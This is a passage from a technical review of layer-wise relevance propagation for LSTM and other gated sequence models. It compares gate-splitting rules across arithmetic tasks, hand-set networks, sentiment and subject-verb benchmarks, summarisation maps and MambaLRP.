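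| Method | First number, 0.8 | Second number, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Signal-take-all | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contextual decomposition, original rule | 0 | −0.6 |
| Equal split | 0 | 0.1 |

Signal-take-all gets this right because both numbers pass through the candidate. At the last step, the old memory receives a relevance of −0.8 and the new content receives 1.0, of which −0.6 goes to the second number and 1.6 to the previous hidden state. The first number therefore receives 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

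Under the equal split, the two amounts of relevance that reach the first number cancel exactly, and the gates' biases absorb half the score. The proportional rule assigns almost no relevance to either number, because gates of 1 receive nearly all of it when the signals are 0.01 or less.

#### Occlusion

Arras and colleagues think occlusion fails because the networks always saw two relevant numbers during training and become unreliable when one is missing. This can happen in our cell because occlusion replaces an input with two zeros, a combination that never occurs in training and that leaves the input gate half open. If we occlude the second number, the half-open gate erases the memory and the output becomes 0 instead of −0.8, the value the cell would give if it kept the first number. Occluding an irrelevant number between the two also erases the memory, so that number receives a relevance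 of 0.8.

Across many sequences, occlusion relevance in our cell would have a correlation of 100 percent for the first number and −71 percent for the second. In the trained networks, the correlations averaged 99 and −69 percent, and three quarters of the relevance fell on irrelevant steps. The match suggests, but does not prove, that the trained networks use the same mechanism.

#### Contextual decomposition

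In our cell, contextual decomposition fails because of its sorting rule, not because of saturated gates, as Arras and colleagues suspect. The second number opens the gate that lets through the reversed copy of the first number, and the original rule assigns this joint effect to neither number. The revised rule of Jumelet and colleagues gives the right answer for both.

Saturation may still matter in trained networks. The correlation for the first number had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across the 50 LSTMs, so the method's accuracy depended heavily on the solution each network had learned.

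### What happens with more memory cells

Arras and colleagues say that passing the arithmetic test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. In their 2019 chapter, they also report that signal-take-all gets worse at the same tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, but they give no figures. They suggest this may be because larger networks also use gates to store the numbers.

Suppose a bias holds the candidate at 0.5 and the number affects only the input gate. If the number raises the gate from 0.5 to 0.7, the stored content rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Signal-take-all would assign all of that content's relevance to the candidate's bias and none to the number.

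Arras and colleagues say the same thing can happen in addition if all the numbers are positive. This makes sense because a gate cannot be negative and so cannot represent a signed number on its own. In their one-cell tasks, the candidate has to carry the numbers, which suits signal-take-all. So the experiment is good evidence for the rule when the candidate carries the content, but it provides little evidence about networks that store content in their gates.

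The suggested remedies are to change the LSTM's design or to use a different rule for products. They came without a test to show which rule would work better in an ordinary LSTM with many cells.

### Networks with weights set by hand

To avoid uncertainty about what a network has learned, Hao chose every weight in four LSTMs that solve simple tasks perfectly. The study used these networks to test occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, the gradient alone, and LRP with the signal-take-all rule.

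| Network | Task | Expected result | LRP's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counter | Does the string contain more a's than b's? | Equal scores for all letters, positive for a and negative for b | No relevance for any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's |
| Subsequence counter | Does the string contain ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between? | Relevance for every letter that belongs to such a pair | Relevance only for letters that complete a pair |
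| Finite-state network | Same as above | Same as above | Relevance only for the last letter |
| Stack network | Which closing bracket must come next? | Highest relevance for the last unclosed bracket | Highest relevance for that bracket, with smaller amounts for other unclosed brackets |

Hao writes in the abstract that all five methods fail to produce the expected explanations. This is true of the set as a whole, but LRP found the matching bracket, and gradient times input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations on the letter counter. The finite-state network was the only one on which every method failed.

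#### The letter counter

The letter counter has one memory cell. Each "a" adds 0.46 to it, each "b" subtracts 0.46, and all three gates stay at 1. For the string "aabbb", the score for "more a's" is −0.43. We would expect a relevance of 0.43 for each "a" and −0.43 for each "b", which add up to the score. LRP instead assigns the whole −0.43 to the last "b".

After "aabb", the memory cancels to exactly zero. A memory of zero receives no relevance, so none passes back to the first four letters. In the earlier worked example, near-cancellation did not inflate the relevances.

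Hao suspected that saturated gates were responsible and tested this by lowering the gate values slightly below 1, so that the letters no longer cancelled exactly. The test used 1,000 strings, each beginning with a stretch of equal numbers of a's and b's.

| Gate value before the sigmoid | Average memory after a balanced stretch | Accuracy (%) | Balanced stretches with no relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
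| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.0013 | 99.8 | 6.5 |
| 8 | −0.00018 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| 10 | −0.000025 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Saturation matters here only because it makes the cancellation exact. The stabiliser adds to the problem because Hao set it to 0.001, which is larger than many of these memory values. We calculate that it leaves the earlier letters with 57 percent of their proper relevance when the memory is 0.0013 in size, and 2 percent when it is 0.000025. Hao changed the gates but not the stabiliser, so we can't tell how many of these cases a smaller stabiliser would have fixed, though it could not have helped where the memory is exactly zero.

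#### The subsequence counter

This network has seven counters. Four count the letters a, b, c and d. The other three count each b, c or d that completes one of the listed pairs, and only these three determine the score.

In the string "acb", the a and the b form a pair. The b supplies the content for its pair counter, whose input gate opens only because an a came earlier. LRP gives all the relevance to the b and none to the a. The signal-take-all rule causes this failure, since the a affects the score only through a gate.

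Hao did not test other LRP rules, but we can calculate the equal split's result from the published weights. The score for "acb" is 0.53. The equal split gives 0.22 to the a, 0.13 to the b and nothing to the c, and biases absorb the rest, so it identifies the right letters in a network where signal-take-all misses one.

The amounts of relevance are less convincing than the choice of letters. The gate's pre-activation is 4, the sum of 54 from the counter for a and −50 from a bias. The epsilon rule therefore multiplies the gate's relevance by more than 13 before passing it to the a. Without this multiplication, the a would receive less than 0.02.

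#### The finite-state network

The finite-state network instead solves the same task by tracking which of a few possible states it is in. Each letter moves it to a new state. The forget gate clears the memory at every step. The candidate encodes only the current letter, while the input gate uses the previous hidden state to select the correct new state.

All the network's information about earlier letters therefore passes through the input gate. Signal-take-all gives gates no relevance, so all the relevance goes to the last letter. Hao does not give this explanation, but it follows from the weights. Gradient times input also highlights only the last letter, in its case because the input gate is saturated and has a slope of almost zero.

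#### The stack network

The stack network keeps a list of unclosed brackets, and its prediction depends on the most recent one, at the top of the list. When a bracket closes, the network calculates the new top from a weighted sum of the remaining brackets. Each bracket has twice the weight of the one below it, so the top one always determines the result.

This sum is inside the candidate, so LRP can propagate relevance through it. The relevance of the other unclosed brackets reflects their smaller weights, and brackets of the opposite type receive negative relevance. LRP works well on this network even though the candidate is heavily saturated, which makes all three gradient-based methods give zero everywhere.

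#### Removing letters

Hao also ran a removal test on the two subsequence networks. The test repeatedly removes the letter with the highest relevance until the string contains none of the four pairs. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Subsequence counter (%) | Finite-state network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
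| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random removal | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Gradient alone | 97.8 | 96.0 |

On the subsequence counter, LRP does about as well as occlusion and gradient times input, even though it misses the first letter of each pair. Removing either letter breaks the pair, so a method can do fairly well by finding only one. Removal tests on ordinary text may hide the same weakness.

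### Finding a zero in a sequence of digits

In *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Yang, Tresp and colleagues (2018) checked their version of LRP on sequences of up to 32 handwritten digits. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 sequences to detect whether each contained a zero, tested it on 1,000 others and repeated the experiment five times.

The LSTM was right 97.2 percent of the time. The area under the ROC curve measured how well relevance located the zeros. This is the probability that a randomly chosen zero ranks above a randomly chosen other digit, and it was 0.987, where 0.5 is chance. In one example, a 6 written to look very much like a zero also received high relevance.

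Yang and colleagues derived the signal-take-all rule by treating the gate as a connection weight. The signal is then the only input to the product, so the epsilon rule assigns it all the relevance. This derivation assumes that a gate is a weight, which is the point in dispute. Their published algorithm also propagates relevance back through time only through the hidden states, without a separate step for the cell state.

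The digit test is easier than subtraction because a method passes if it ranks zeros above other digits, whatever exact amounts of relevance it assigns. Arras and colleagues similarly say that relevance is practically a yes-or-no quantity in this test. Yang and colleagues tested no other product rule, so the result shows that their implementation works but not that signal-take-all is better than the alternatives.

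#### The clinical application

They then applied the method to treatment decisions for metastatic breast cancer. The network, trained on data from 1,048 patients, predicted whether a patient would receive antihormone therapy or chemotherapy. It was right for 76 percent of the 150 test patients. A clinician who reviewed 69 of these cases agreed with the actual treatment in 75 percent of them, while the network matched it in 81 percent.

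LRP often linked antihormone therapy to positive oestrogen receptor status and older age. It linked chemotherapy to invasive tumours, younger age, and metastases in the lungs and liver. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations largely agree with clinical knowledge and guidelines.

This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence about the gates. All the features just listed describe the patient before the study and go through a feed-forward network. The LSTM handles only later events, of which patients had about three on average. Agreement with guidelines also doesn't show that the network reached its decision that way, because readers can find a medical reason for many features once they know which treatment the network chose. For example, one of the main LSTM features for chemotherapy was complete remission of a metastasis, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a hint of progressing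 cancer.

### Later synthetic benchmarks

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, created 70 synthetic datasets with 50 features measured at 50 time steps. In most datasets, they raised some values by a fixed amount for one class and lowered them for the other, so they knew where the useful information was. They tested LSTMs and other networks that classified more than 95 percent of cases correctly.

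The benchmark includes DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion, but not LRP. When Ismail and colleagues replaced the values that a method ranked highest, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell about as fast as it did with a random ranking. Overall, across the networks, the methods could often find the right time steps but not the right features within them.

These results are harder to interpret than those of the arithmetic test. Ismail and colleagues point out that a network may not need all the informative values to classify a case correctly, so a method that leaves some of them out might still describe the network accurately. They therefore combined the known positions with the drop in accuracy, but this still does not show exactly what a trained LSTM uses.

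They also propose a correction that scores each time step and then the features within it, which substantially improved the results of several methods. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) uses the same benchmark to test a change to training, and reports improvements for an LSTM that can also attend to inputs from other time steps. Neither result shows how to divide relevance at a gate.

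### When the right answer is disputed

The arithmetic test favours signal-take-all, while the results on Hao's subsequence networks count against it, partly because the two studies rest on different assumptions about whether an input should receive relevance for opening a gate.

Arras and colleagues removed the markers from the adding task. With markers, the correct relevance scores would depend on how we define relevance. If a marker opens a gate that lets the number 0.8 into memory, removing either the marker or the number would lower the output by 0.8. The Shapley value with a baseline of zero would give each of them 0.4, while signal-take-all would give 0.8 to the number and nothing to the marker.

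Without markers, a relevant number must itself open the gate, as in our hand-built cell. The test can then show that a rule assigns relevance to the wrong inputs, but no separate event in it matters only because it opens a gate. The coin-collecting task in the 2019 chapter does include such an event, and signal-take-all fails to identify it.

Hao's test does the opposite and requires relevance for the a in "acb". Any nonzero relevance passes, so the test can show whether a method detects a gating event but not whether the amount of relevance is right.

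Whether the irrelevant numbers in the arithmetic task should receive relevance depends on what we compare them with. In our hand-built cell, these numbers keep the input gate closed, which protects the memory. Replacing one with zeros can change the output, but replacing it with another irrelevant number does not. The second comparison is more reasonable because it uses inputs like those in the training data. By that comparison, irrelevant numbers should receive no relevance, so the poor results of the other LRP rules are a real failure.

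We can avoid the dispute by first deciding what the explanation is for. To find out which letters would change the answer if removed, we can remove them and run the network again. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such direct tests can outperform many complex methods once the task is clearly defined. They also prove that some widely used methods, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Their proof covers methods whose scores add up to the output and that are linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. It is less clear how the proof applies to LRP, whose results depend on how a network is built as well as what it computes.

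Another option is to score pairs of inputs. In "acb", the a and the b matter together, so scoring the pair avoids dividing the credit between them. Jumelet and Zuidema tested such methods on small LSTMs with 20 hidden units that they had trained to perfect accuracy on artificial languages. Some methods recovered the rules of the language under certain settings, but the results varied widely. They found that success on these small tasks may not predict success on a large language model.

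*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that very simple models with known behaviour may not represent the large networks people use in practice. This concern also applies to the tests of LRP. The LSTMs in the arithmetic test had one memory cell, and Hao's had gates that were almost completely open or closed. A trained LSTM language model has hundreds of cells or more, and its gates can take any value between open and closed.

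## Tests on trained language and sequence models

Nobody knows beforehand which words a network trained on real text relies on for a prediction, so researchers can't compare LRP's explanation with a right answer. Some researchers delete the words that LRP ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Others choose a task in which one part of the text ought to matter most, such as the subject of a sentence when a network chooses between "is" and "are".

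### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues ran deletion tests in 2017 and 2019 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, each labeled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Their model, a bidirectional LSTM from other researchers' earlier work, chose the right label for 46.3 percent of the test sentences and was right 82.9 percent of the time when it only had to tell positive from negative.

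The tests used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. When the network had classified a sentence correctly, the tests deleted words in decreasing order of relevance to the true class, so a good method should make accuracy fall quickly. When the network had been wrong, they deleted words in increasing order, starting with those that counted most strongly against the true class, so accuracy should rise.

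In 2017, Arras and colleagues replaced up to five word vectors per sentence with zeros. They compared LRP under the signal-take-all rule with random deletion and with the squared gradient, which sums the squared derivatives for each word. LRP had the largest effect in both parts of the test. It did slightly better when biases absorbed their share of the relevance than when that share was spread over the inputs.

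The 2019 test covered more methods and removed one, two or three words from each sentence. Arras and colleagues put the results on a scale from random deletion to occlusion:

$$
\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{method}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{occlusion}}},
$$

where $A$ is the accuracy after deletion. The occlusion method in this formula ranks each word by how much the probability of the true class drops without it.

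| Method | Decreasing order | Increasing order |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, class probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

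The standard deviations are below 16 points for decreasing order and below 5 for increasing order, so the differences among the top four methods in the first column mean little. The squared gradient does worse than random deletion in the second column because it is never negative, so its lowest values pick out words that hardly matter rather than words that oppose the true class.

Probability-based occlusion has an advantage because it ranks words by almost the same operation that the test performs. It can also detect when a word lowers the true class's probability by raising another class's score, which a method that explains only the true class's score cannot do. Occlusion based on the class score has the same limitation and gets 50 in the second column, close to LRP's 49. LRP's score is therefore probably due more to the choice of what to explain than to any fault in how it handles gates.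 Starting the backward pass from a difference between two class scores might help.

Deleting words also produces broken sentences unlike those in the training data. Poerner and colleagues warn that this may introduce artefacts, because the network could be reacting to the broken sentence rather than to the loss of the word. Random deletion also breaks sentences, so it controls for this, but only partly, because removing a verb does more damage than removing an article.

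#### What the test shows about the gate rules

The equal split did no better than random deletion and much worse than signal-take-all on the same network and sentences. This is the most direct comparison of the rules on a trained LSTM here, but it comes from the researchers who proposed signal-take-all. It also combines each rule with the epsilon rule at the sigmoids, which can inflate a gate's relevance many times over. The proportional rule was at a further disadvantage because its stabiliser was 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the others.

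The poor scores do not prove that gates should receive no relevance, because contextual decomposition and occlusion both did well in the first part of the test. Contextual decomposition credits a word for some of its effects on the gates, and occlusion captures all of them.

An earlier deletion test shows that the product rule matters. In 2017, Ancona and co-workers compared attribution methods on a two-class sentiment LSTM and found that occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients tied for first place, ahead of LRP and DeepLIFT. Poerner and colleagues point out that this version of LRP treated the gates differently. According to Arras and colleagues, it sent relevance through the products by ordinary gradient calculation, which breaks conservation.

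#### Relevance across the whole test set

In 2017, Arras and colleagues also used LRP to rank every word in the test sentences by its relevance to the class "very positive". The top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "excellent", and the bottom ten included "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame". The top ten also contained "screen" and "wall", which express no opinion by themselves. We cannot tell from the list whether the network had learned an accidental association or LRP had assigned relevance to the wrong words. Ranking by the squared gradient instead put "broken-down" and "mournfully" near the top.

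They then measured where in a sentence the relevance fell. For four of the five classes, most of it fell in the second half, perhaps because reviewers tend to put their verdict there. Only the neutral class showed a roughly symmetrical pattern. If relevance simply faded with distance from the last step, every class would show that pattern, because the LSTM that reads forwards would favour the end of the sentence and the one that reads backwards would favour the beginning. This suggests that the pass can carry relevance over many steps in a trained network, despite the repeated multiplication by forget gates.

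The 2019 study used word relevances as weights to combine word vectors into one vector per sentence. In two-dimensional plots, the vectors weighted by LRP relevances separated the five classes most clearly. However, the relevances were computed for the true class, so the vectors already contained information about the label. The plots are therefore weak evidence that the relevances are accurate.

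### How negations receive relevance

Arras and colleagues found large relevances for negations with signal-take-all, although negations seem to be a hard case for it. If "not" works by changing what the network does with the next word, we might expect its effect to run through the gates, which receive no relevance under this rule. The table shows average relevances for the class that the network predicted, taken over short phrases built from word lists. The words shown stand for groups of similar words.

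| Phrase | Predicted class | Relevance of each word | Number of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | Negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | Very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | Very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | Negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the word "not" supports the answer "negative" and "good" opposes it. This can happen without any relevance passing through a gate, because the candidate at the second word is computed partly from the hidden state after the first word.

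Suppose "good" contributes 1 to a candidate's pre-activation and the hidden state left by "not" contributes −2. The candidate is tanh(−1) = −0.76. If the output layer turns this into a score of 0.76 for "negative", the epsilon rule gives "good" a relevance of −0.76 and the hidden state 1.52. The hidden state's relevance then passes back to "not". The two values have the same signs as the measured relevances and a similar ratio.

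The network could also negate "good" by closing the input gate when "good" arrives. Then "not" would receive no relevance for blocking the word, and "good" would receive little because little of its content got through. The heatmaps suggest that the trained network relies at least partly on the candidate, but they can't show how much of the negation happens in the gates.

The same question applies to "very". The positive words in these phrases belonged to the class "positive" on their own, so adding "very" moved the phrase to "very positive". Yet "very" receives only 1.1 of the total relevance of 5.6, or 20 percent. Part of its effect may run through gates, but LRP also divides up the whole score for "very positive", and "good" contributes a great deal to that score by itself. If relevance means a share of the whole score, a small share for "very" could be correct.

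The relevance of a negation depends on its context, unlike a score from a fixed list of positive and negative words. In the 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" had positive relevance before words such as "worth" and "funny", and negative relevance before "waste" and "horrible".

The phrases in the table are a favourable sample. Arras and colleagues started with eight negations and 50 positive words, and the network classified 60 percent of the combinations as negative. They kept the five negations that worked most reliably ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor") and averaged only over the phrases that the network classified as negative. They left out negated negative words because the network classified 81 percent of those phrases as negative and 18 percent as very negative, despite the negation.

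Heatmaps can help to locate a network's errors. The network misclassified the very positive sentence "it never fails to engage us", and its heatmap gives weight to "fails" but not to "never". The network recognised the negation in the shorter "never engages us". Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never" in the full sentence. They recommend explaining the class the network predicted, because this gave more helpful heatmaps than explaining the true class.

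### Finding the right part of a text

Poerner and colleagues, who did not help develop LRP, designed tests that leave the sentences intact. Their experiments are independent, although they adapted their LRP code from that of Arras and colleagues. They tested a GRU, an LSTM, a convolutional network and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolutions over neighbouring words with a simpler gated memory.

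Poerner and colleagues ran the hybrid-document test described in the section on sigmoid and tanh. Each hybrid document joins ten random sentences from newsgroup posts on 20 topics or from Yelp reviews with two classes. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class. The researchers also used 188 ordinary newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

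The fourth test uses Wikipedia sentences that stop just before the verb. The network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, and a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject highest. Grammar software can supply the labels instead of people, so the test could cover about 1.4 million correct predictions.

The table gives the percentage of hits on the LSTMs.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Words marked by a person | Subject of the verb |
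|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT, signal-take-all | 94 | 78 | 70 | 85 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 72 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 21 | 78 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, runs the network on 3,000 random extracts of one to six words and fits a simple linear model to the results. It performed best on the hybrid newsgroup posts but poorly on subject-verb agreement, since a short extract often leaves out either the subject or the words that separate it from the verb.

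Cell decomposition, which Murdoch and Szlam published in 2017, measures how much of each step's memory survives all the later forget gates. It treats gates as fixed multipliers, as signal-take-all does, but ignores the route through the previous hidden state. On the LSTMs it nearly matches LRP, so the direct route through memory seems to carry most of what these tests can detect. On the GRUs it scores 54 percent on the words marked by a person, against 85 percent for LRP. LRP's fuller backward pass therefore seems worthwhile, at least for GRUs.

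LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across all the networks. On the four gated networks, LRP scored 84 to 92 percent on Yelp, 79 to 85 percent on the newsgroup hybrids, and 86 to 91 percent on subjects. These results support the signal-take-all rule as a practical choice, but they don't show that it beats the other product rules, which Poerner and colleagues did not test. Gradient methods scored lower, but their scores don't isolate the effect of letting relevance into the gates, because these methods also suffer from saturation.

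#### Limits of the hit counts

With only two classes, a random word scores 70 percent on Yelp, which leaves little room for good methods to score higher. On the verb test, always choosing the last word before the verb scores 66 percent. Even if LRP found the subject in every sentence where this rule works, it must also have found it in at least 59 percent of the others to reach 86 percent overall. The same calculation gives a minimum of 21 percent for gradient times input.

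A miss can result from the test's assumptions rather than an error in the method. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, so a relevant word may come from the "wrong" document. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, but it is not the subject. Human annotations can also miss words that a network uses. LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as relevant in a newsgroup post, but the human annotator did not. The name occurs 13 times in the posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a network may well have learned to associate it with electronics.

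Poerner and colleagues argue that such exceptions affect all methods and do not prevent a fair comparison. This seems reasonable for large differences, such as 74 versus 14 percent, but less so for differences of two or three points. A hit also depends only on the top-ranked word, so the test does not measure whether the other words received the right amounts.

When the LSTM predicted the wrong grammatical number for the verb, LRP ranked a noun with that number first, rather than the subject, in 52 percent of cases. Random choice picked such a noun in 12 percent.

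### Using relevance to study subject and verb

Hao, working independently of LRP's developers, assumed that LRP is accurate and used it to find out whether a network relies on the subject. Poerner and colleagues had assumed that their network does, and used this assumption to test explanation methods.

The network was an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. Hao gave it the beginnings of sentences built from fixed templates and computed each word's relevance to the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect forms of the verb. The ranking uses the absolute value of relevance, so a word with a strongly negative relevance can also rank first.

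We calculated the last column of the table, which gives the percentage we would expect if every labelled part of the template were equally likely to rank first.

| Template and example | Correct verb (%) | Subject ranked first (%) | By chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: The senators *laugh* | 100 | 65 | 50 |
| Verb inside a relative clause: The manager that the skater *admires* | 90 | 54 | 20 |
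| The same without "that" | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Reported statement: The mechanic said the manager *laughs* | 96 | 55 | 20 |
| Across a prepositional phrase: The surgeon in front of the ministers *laughs* | 84 | 32 | 20 |
| Across a subject relative clause: The customer that hates the dancer *laughs* | 87 | 46 | 17 |
| Across an object relative clause: The officers that the parents hate *laugh* | 69 | 16 | 17 |
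| The same without "that" | 57 | 20 | 20 |
| Two short verb phrases: The farmers smile and *swim* | 99 | 25 | 25 |
| Two verb phrases, the first long: The senator knows many different foreign languages and *is* | 81 | 23 | 20 |

The network chose the correct verb more often in templates where the subject ranked first more often (correlation 0.65). Hao concludes that the network usually matches the verb with its subject and does not depend on accidental patterns. In the object relative clauses, the subject ranked first about as often as chance would predict, and Hao concludes that the network can't handle this construction.

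The correlation is calculated from only ten templates and depends heavily on the two with object relative clauses. Without those two, it falls to about 0.37. It is therefore modest evidence about either the network or LRP.

Templates with two verb phrases are a problem for any test that counts LRP as correct only when the subject ranks first. In sentences like "The farmers smile and swim", the network is right 99 percent of the time, but the subject ranks first only as often as it would by chance. The first verb and the word "and" receive high relevance instead. This makes sense because two verbs joined by "and" usually share a subject, so the network can copy the number from the first verb. The test would therefore mark LRP as wrong for what may be an accurate description of the network.

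#### Why "the" ranks so high

The simple template has only two words before the verb, "The" and the subject. If the subject ranks first in 65 percent of these sentences, "The" must rank first in the other 35 percent, even though it has the same form before singular and plural nouns.

Some of this relevance may reflect real use of the first word. Hao found that changing only that word, from "the" to "The", raised accuracy from 65 to 84 percent across prepositional phrases and from 68 to 87 percent across subject relative clauses. The network therefore does use the word, perhaps as a sign that the next noun is the subject. This is stronger evidence than the relevance because it comes from changing the input.

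The size of the relevance is harder to interpret. Across the templates, the relevance of a noun and that of its article have a correlation of −0.73, and Hao fits the line

$$
R(\text{article and noun}) = 0.287\,R(\text{noun}) + 0.642 .
$$

A noun with a relevance of 4 would thus have an article with a relevance of about −2.2, for a total of 1.8. Hao interprets the article as adjusting the strength of the noun's information. Alternatively, the two words may contribute terms of opposite sign to the same sums, and the epsilon rule may give both terms large relevances that mostly cancel. In that case, the total for the phrase would be more reliable than the relevance of each word. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

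#### Checking a hypothesis from the relevances

Hao's analysis of the word "like" shows a more reliable way to use relevance. In object relative clauses, "like" received far more relevance than other verbs. Hao suspected that its many uses, as a verb, preposition, noun or adjective, affected the network's behaviour. Removing all sentences with "like" or "likes" raised accuracy from 81 to 95 percent in the template with a long first verb phrase, and from 85 to 93 percent for verbs inside a relative clause without "that". Accuracy in the object relative clauses rose by only one or two percentage points.

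This also explained why the subject still had more relevance than the other noun when the network made mistakes on verbs inside relative clauses. The mistakes came largely from a preference for "like" over "likes", whatever the subject was. This explanation came from the relevance scores and was then tested with accuracy figures, which don't depend on LRP.

Hao's results depend on the accuracy of the signal-take-all rule, and Hao's hand-built networks show that this rule can miss a word that acts only through a gate. A low relevance for the subject could therefore mean either that the network did not use the subject or that the subject's grammatical number reached the verb through a gate. In the object relative clauses, the network's low accuracy makes the first explanation more plausible.

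### Maps that fail on some texts

*Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (Tuckey, Broda and Russo, 2019) applied signal-take-all to a harder task, again independently of LRP's developers. A bidirectional LSTM takes up to 400 words of a news article as input, and a second LSTM generates a summary. For each output word, an attention mechanism gives the second LSTM a weighted mixture of the first LSTM's states. The paper treats the attention weights as gates, so they receive no relevance.

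For each article, Tuckey and colleagues made a separate relevance map for each of the first 50 words of the summary. The 50 maps were almost identical, even for unrelated words such as "the" and "investigation". The attention weights changed greatly from one output word to the next, but removing the relevance that passed through the attention mechanism made little difference to the maps. They think the network relied mostly on the information the first LSTM passed on at the start, and that attention changed the result only slightly.

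To test the maps, the researchers averaged each input word's absolute relevance over all 50 maps, deleted either the most or the least relevant words, and generated a new summary. In one example, deleting the top 7 percent reduced the summary to a repeated marker for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7 percent left readable sentences. In another, the two deletions damaged the summary about equally, so the map had not identified the words that mattered.

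It was impossible to tell by looking at the maps which ones would pass, which is a reason for caution about studies that judge explanations by eye. For example, Weinzierl and colleagues show heatmaps for four sequences of activities, two from a help desk and two from an order-handling process. In the help-desk examples, the activity "Resolve ticket" is highly relevant to the prediction that the process will end. This explanation is plausible, but Weinzierl and colleagues did not test whether the network's prediction depended on that activity.

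The summarisation results are hard to generalise. Tuckey and colleagues give individual examples but no overall failure rate. Their network often repeated itself and got facts wrong, so it may have used the article in an unusual way. Because they averaged the maps, the deletion test can't show whether a map correctly explains a particular output word. They tried no other product rule, so the failures could come from the treatment of gates, the treatment of attention or the averaging.

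### Evidence from Mamba

Mamba, a newer gated sequence model, lets researchers test gate treatments in larger networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their method, MambaLRP, on language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on an image model. Two of the researchers, Montavon and Müller, also helped develop LRP and signal-take-all, so these tests are not independent.

The main test replaces parts of the input step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. Each run produces a curve of the predicted class's score, and the result is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. A higher result is better. Using both orders reduces the influence of unnatural inputs, because both curves include damaged texts or images. MambaLRP did best on all four text datasets and on ImageNet, where its result was 4.72, compared with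 2.55 for a simpler version of LRP and −0.02 for gradient times input, which did about as well as a random ranking.

They also hid a passkey at different positions in a long text of repeated filler sentences and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter model to retrieve it. MambaLRP's top-ranked words accurately located the passkey. The assumption about what the network uses is safer here than in the verb tests, because the filler contains no other clue to the answer. But like the search for a zero among handwritten digits, this only tests whether the method assigns relevance to the right place.

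Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested which parts of MambaLRP matter by replacing its special rules, one at a time, with ordinary gradient calculation. The table shows the results for the image model and for the smallest language model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two classes.

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary gradients at the SiLU activation function | 1.943 | 4.618 |
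| Ordinary gradients at the gate on the memory's output | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Ordinary gradients at the memory's input-dependent parameters | 0.577 | 0.144 |

MambaLRP holds the memory's parameters, the counterparts of an LSTM's forget and input gates, constant. Letting the gradient pass through them causes the largest loss, lowering the result by 71 percent on SST-2 and 97 percent on ImageNet. This supports the idea behind signal-take-all for gates that control a memory, but the test compared holding the parameters constant only with using the gradient, not with an equal split or a neutral baseline.

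In the output gate test, both versions give equal amounts of relevance to the gate and the signal, but the ordinary gradient doubles the total. The drop of 13 to 15 percent therefore measures the harm done by double counting and is not evidence for giving relevance to gates. Mamba has connections that bypass each block, so the doubling exaggerates some routes compared with others.

In the separate comparison mentioned earlier, the equal split did better than holding one factor constant, which is evidence against using signal-take-all at every gate in every network. The gate in that comparison scales the memory's output once per block, so the equal split does not halve relevance repeatedly, as it does at an LSTM's forget gate. The closest counterpart in an LSTM is the output gate, but the 2019 deletion test applied each rule to all three gates at once, so it did not test the output gate separately.

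## Networks redesigned so that relevance can be traced

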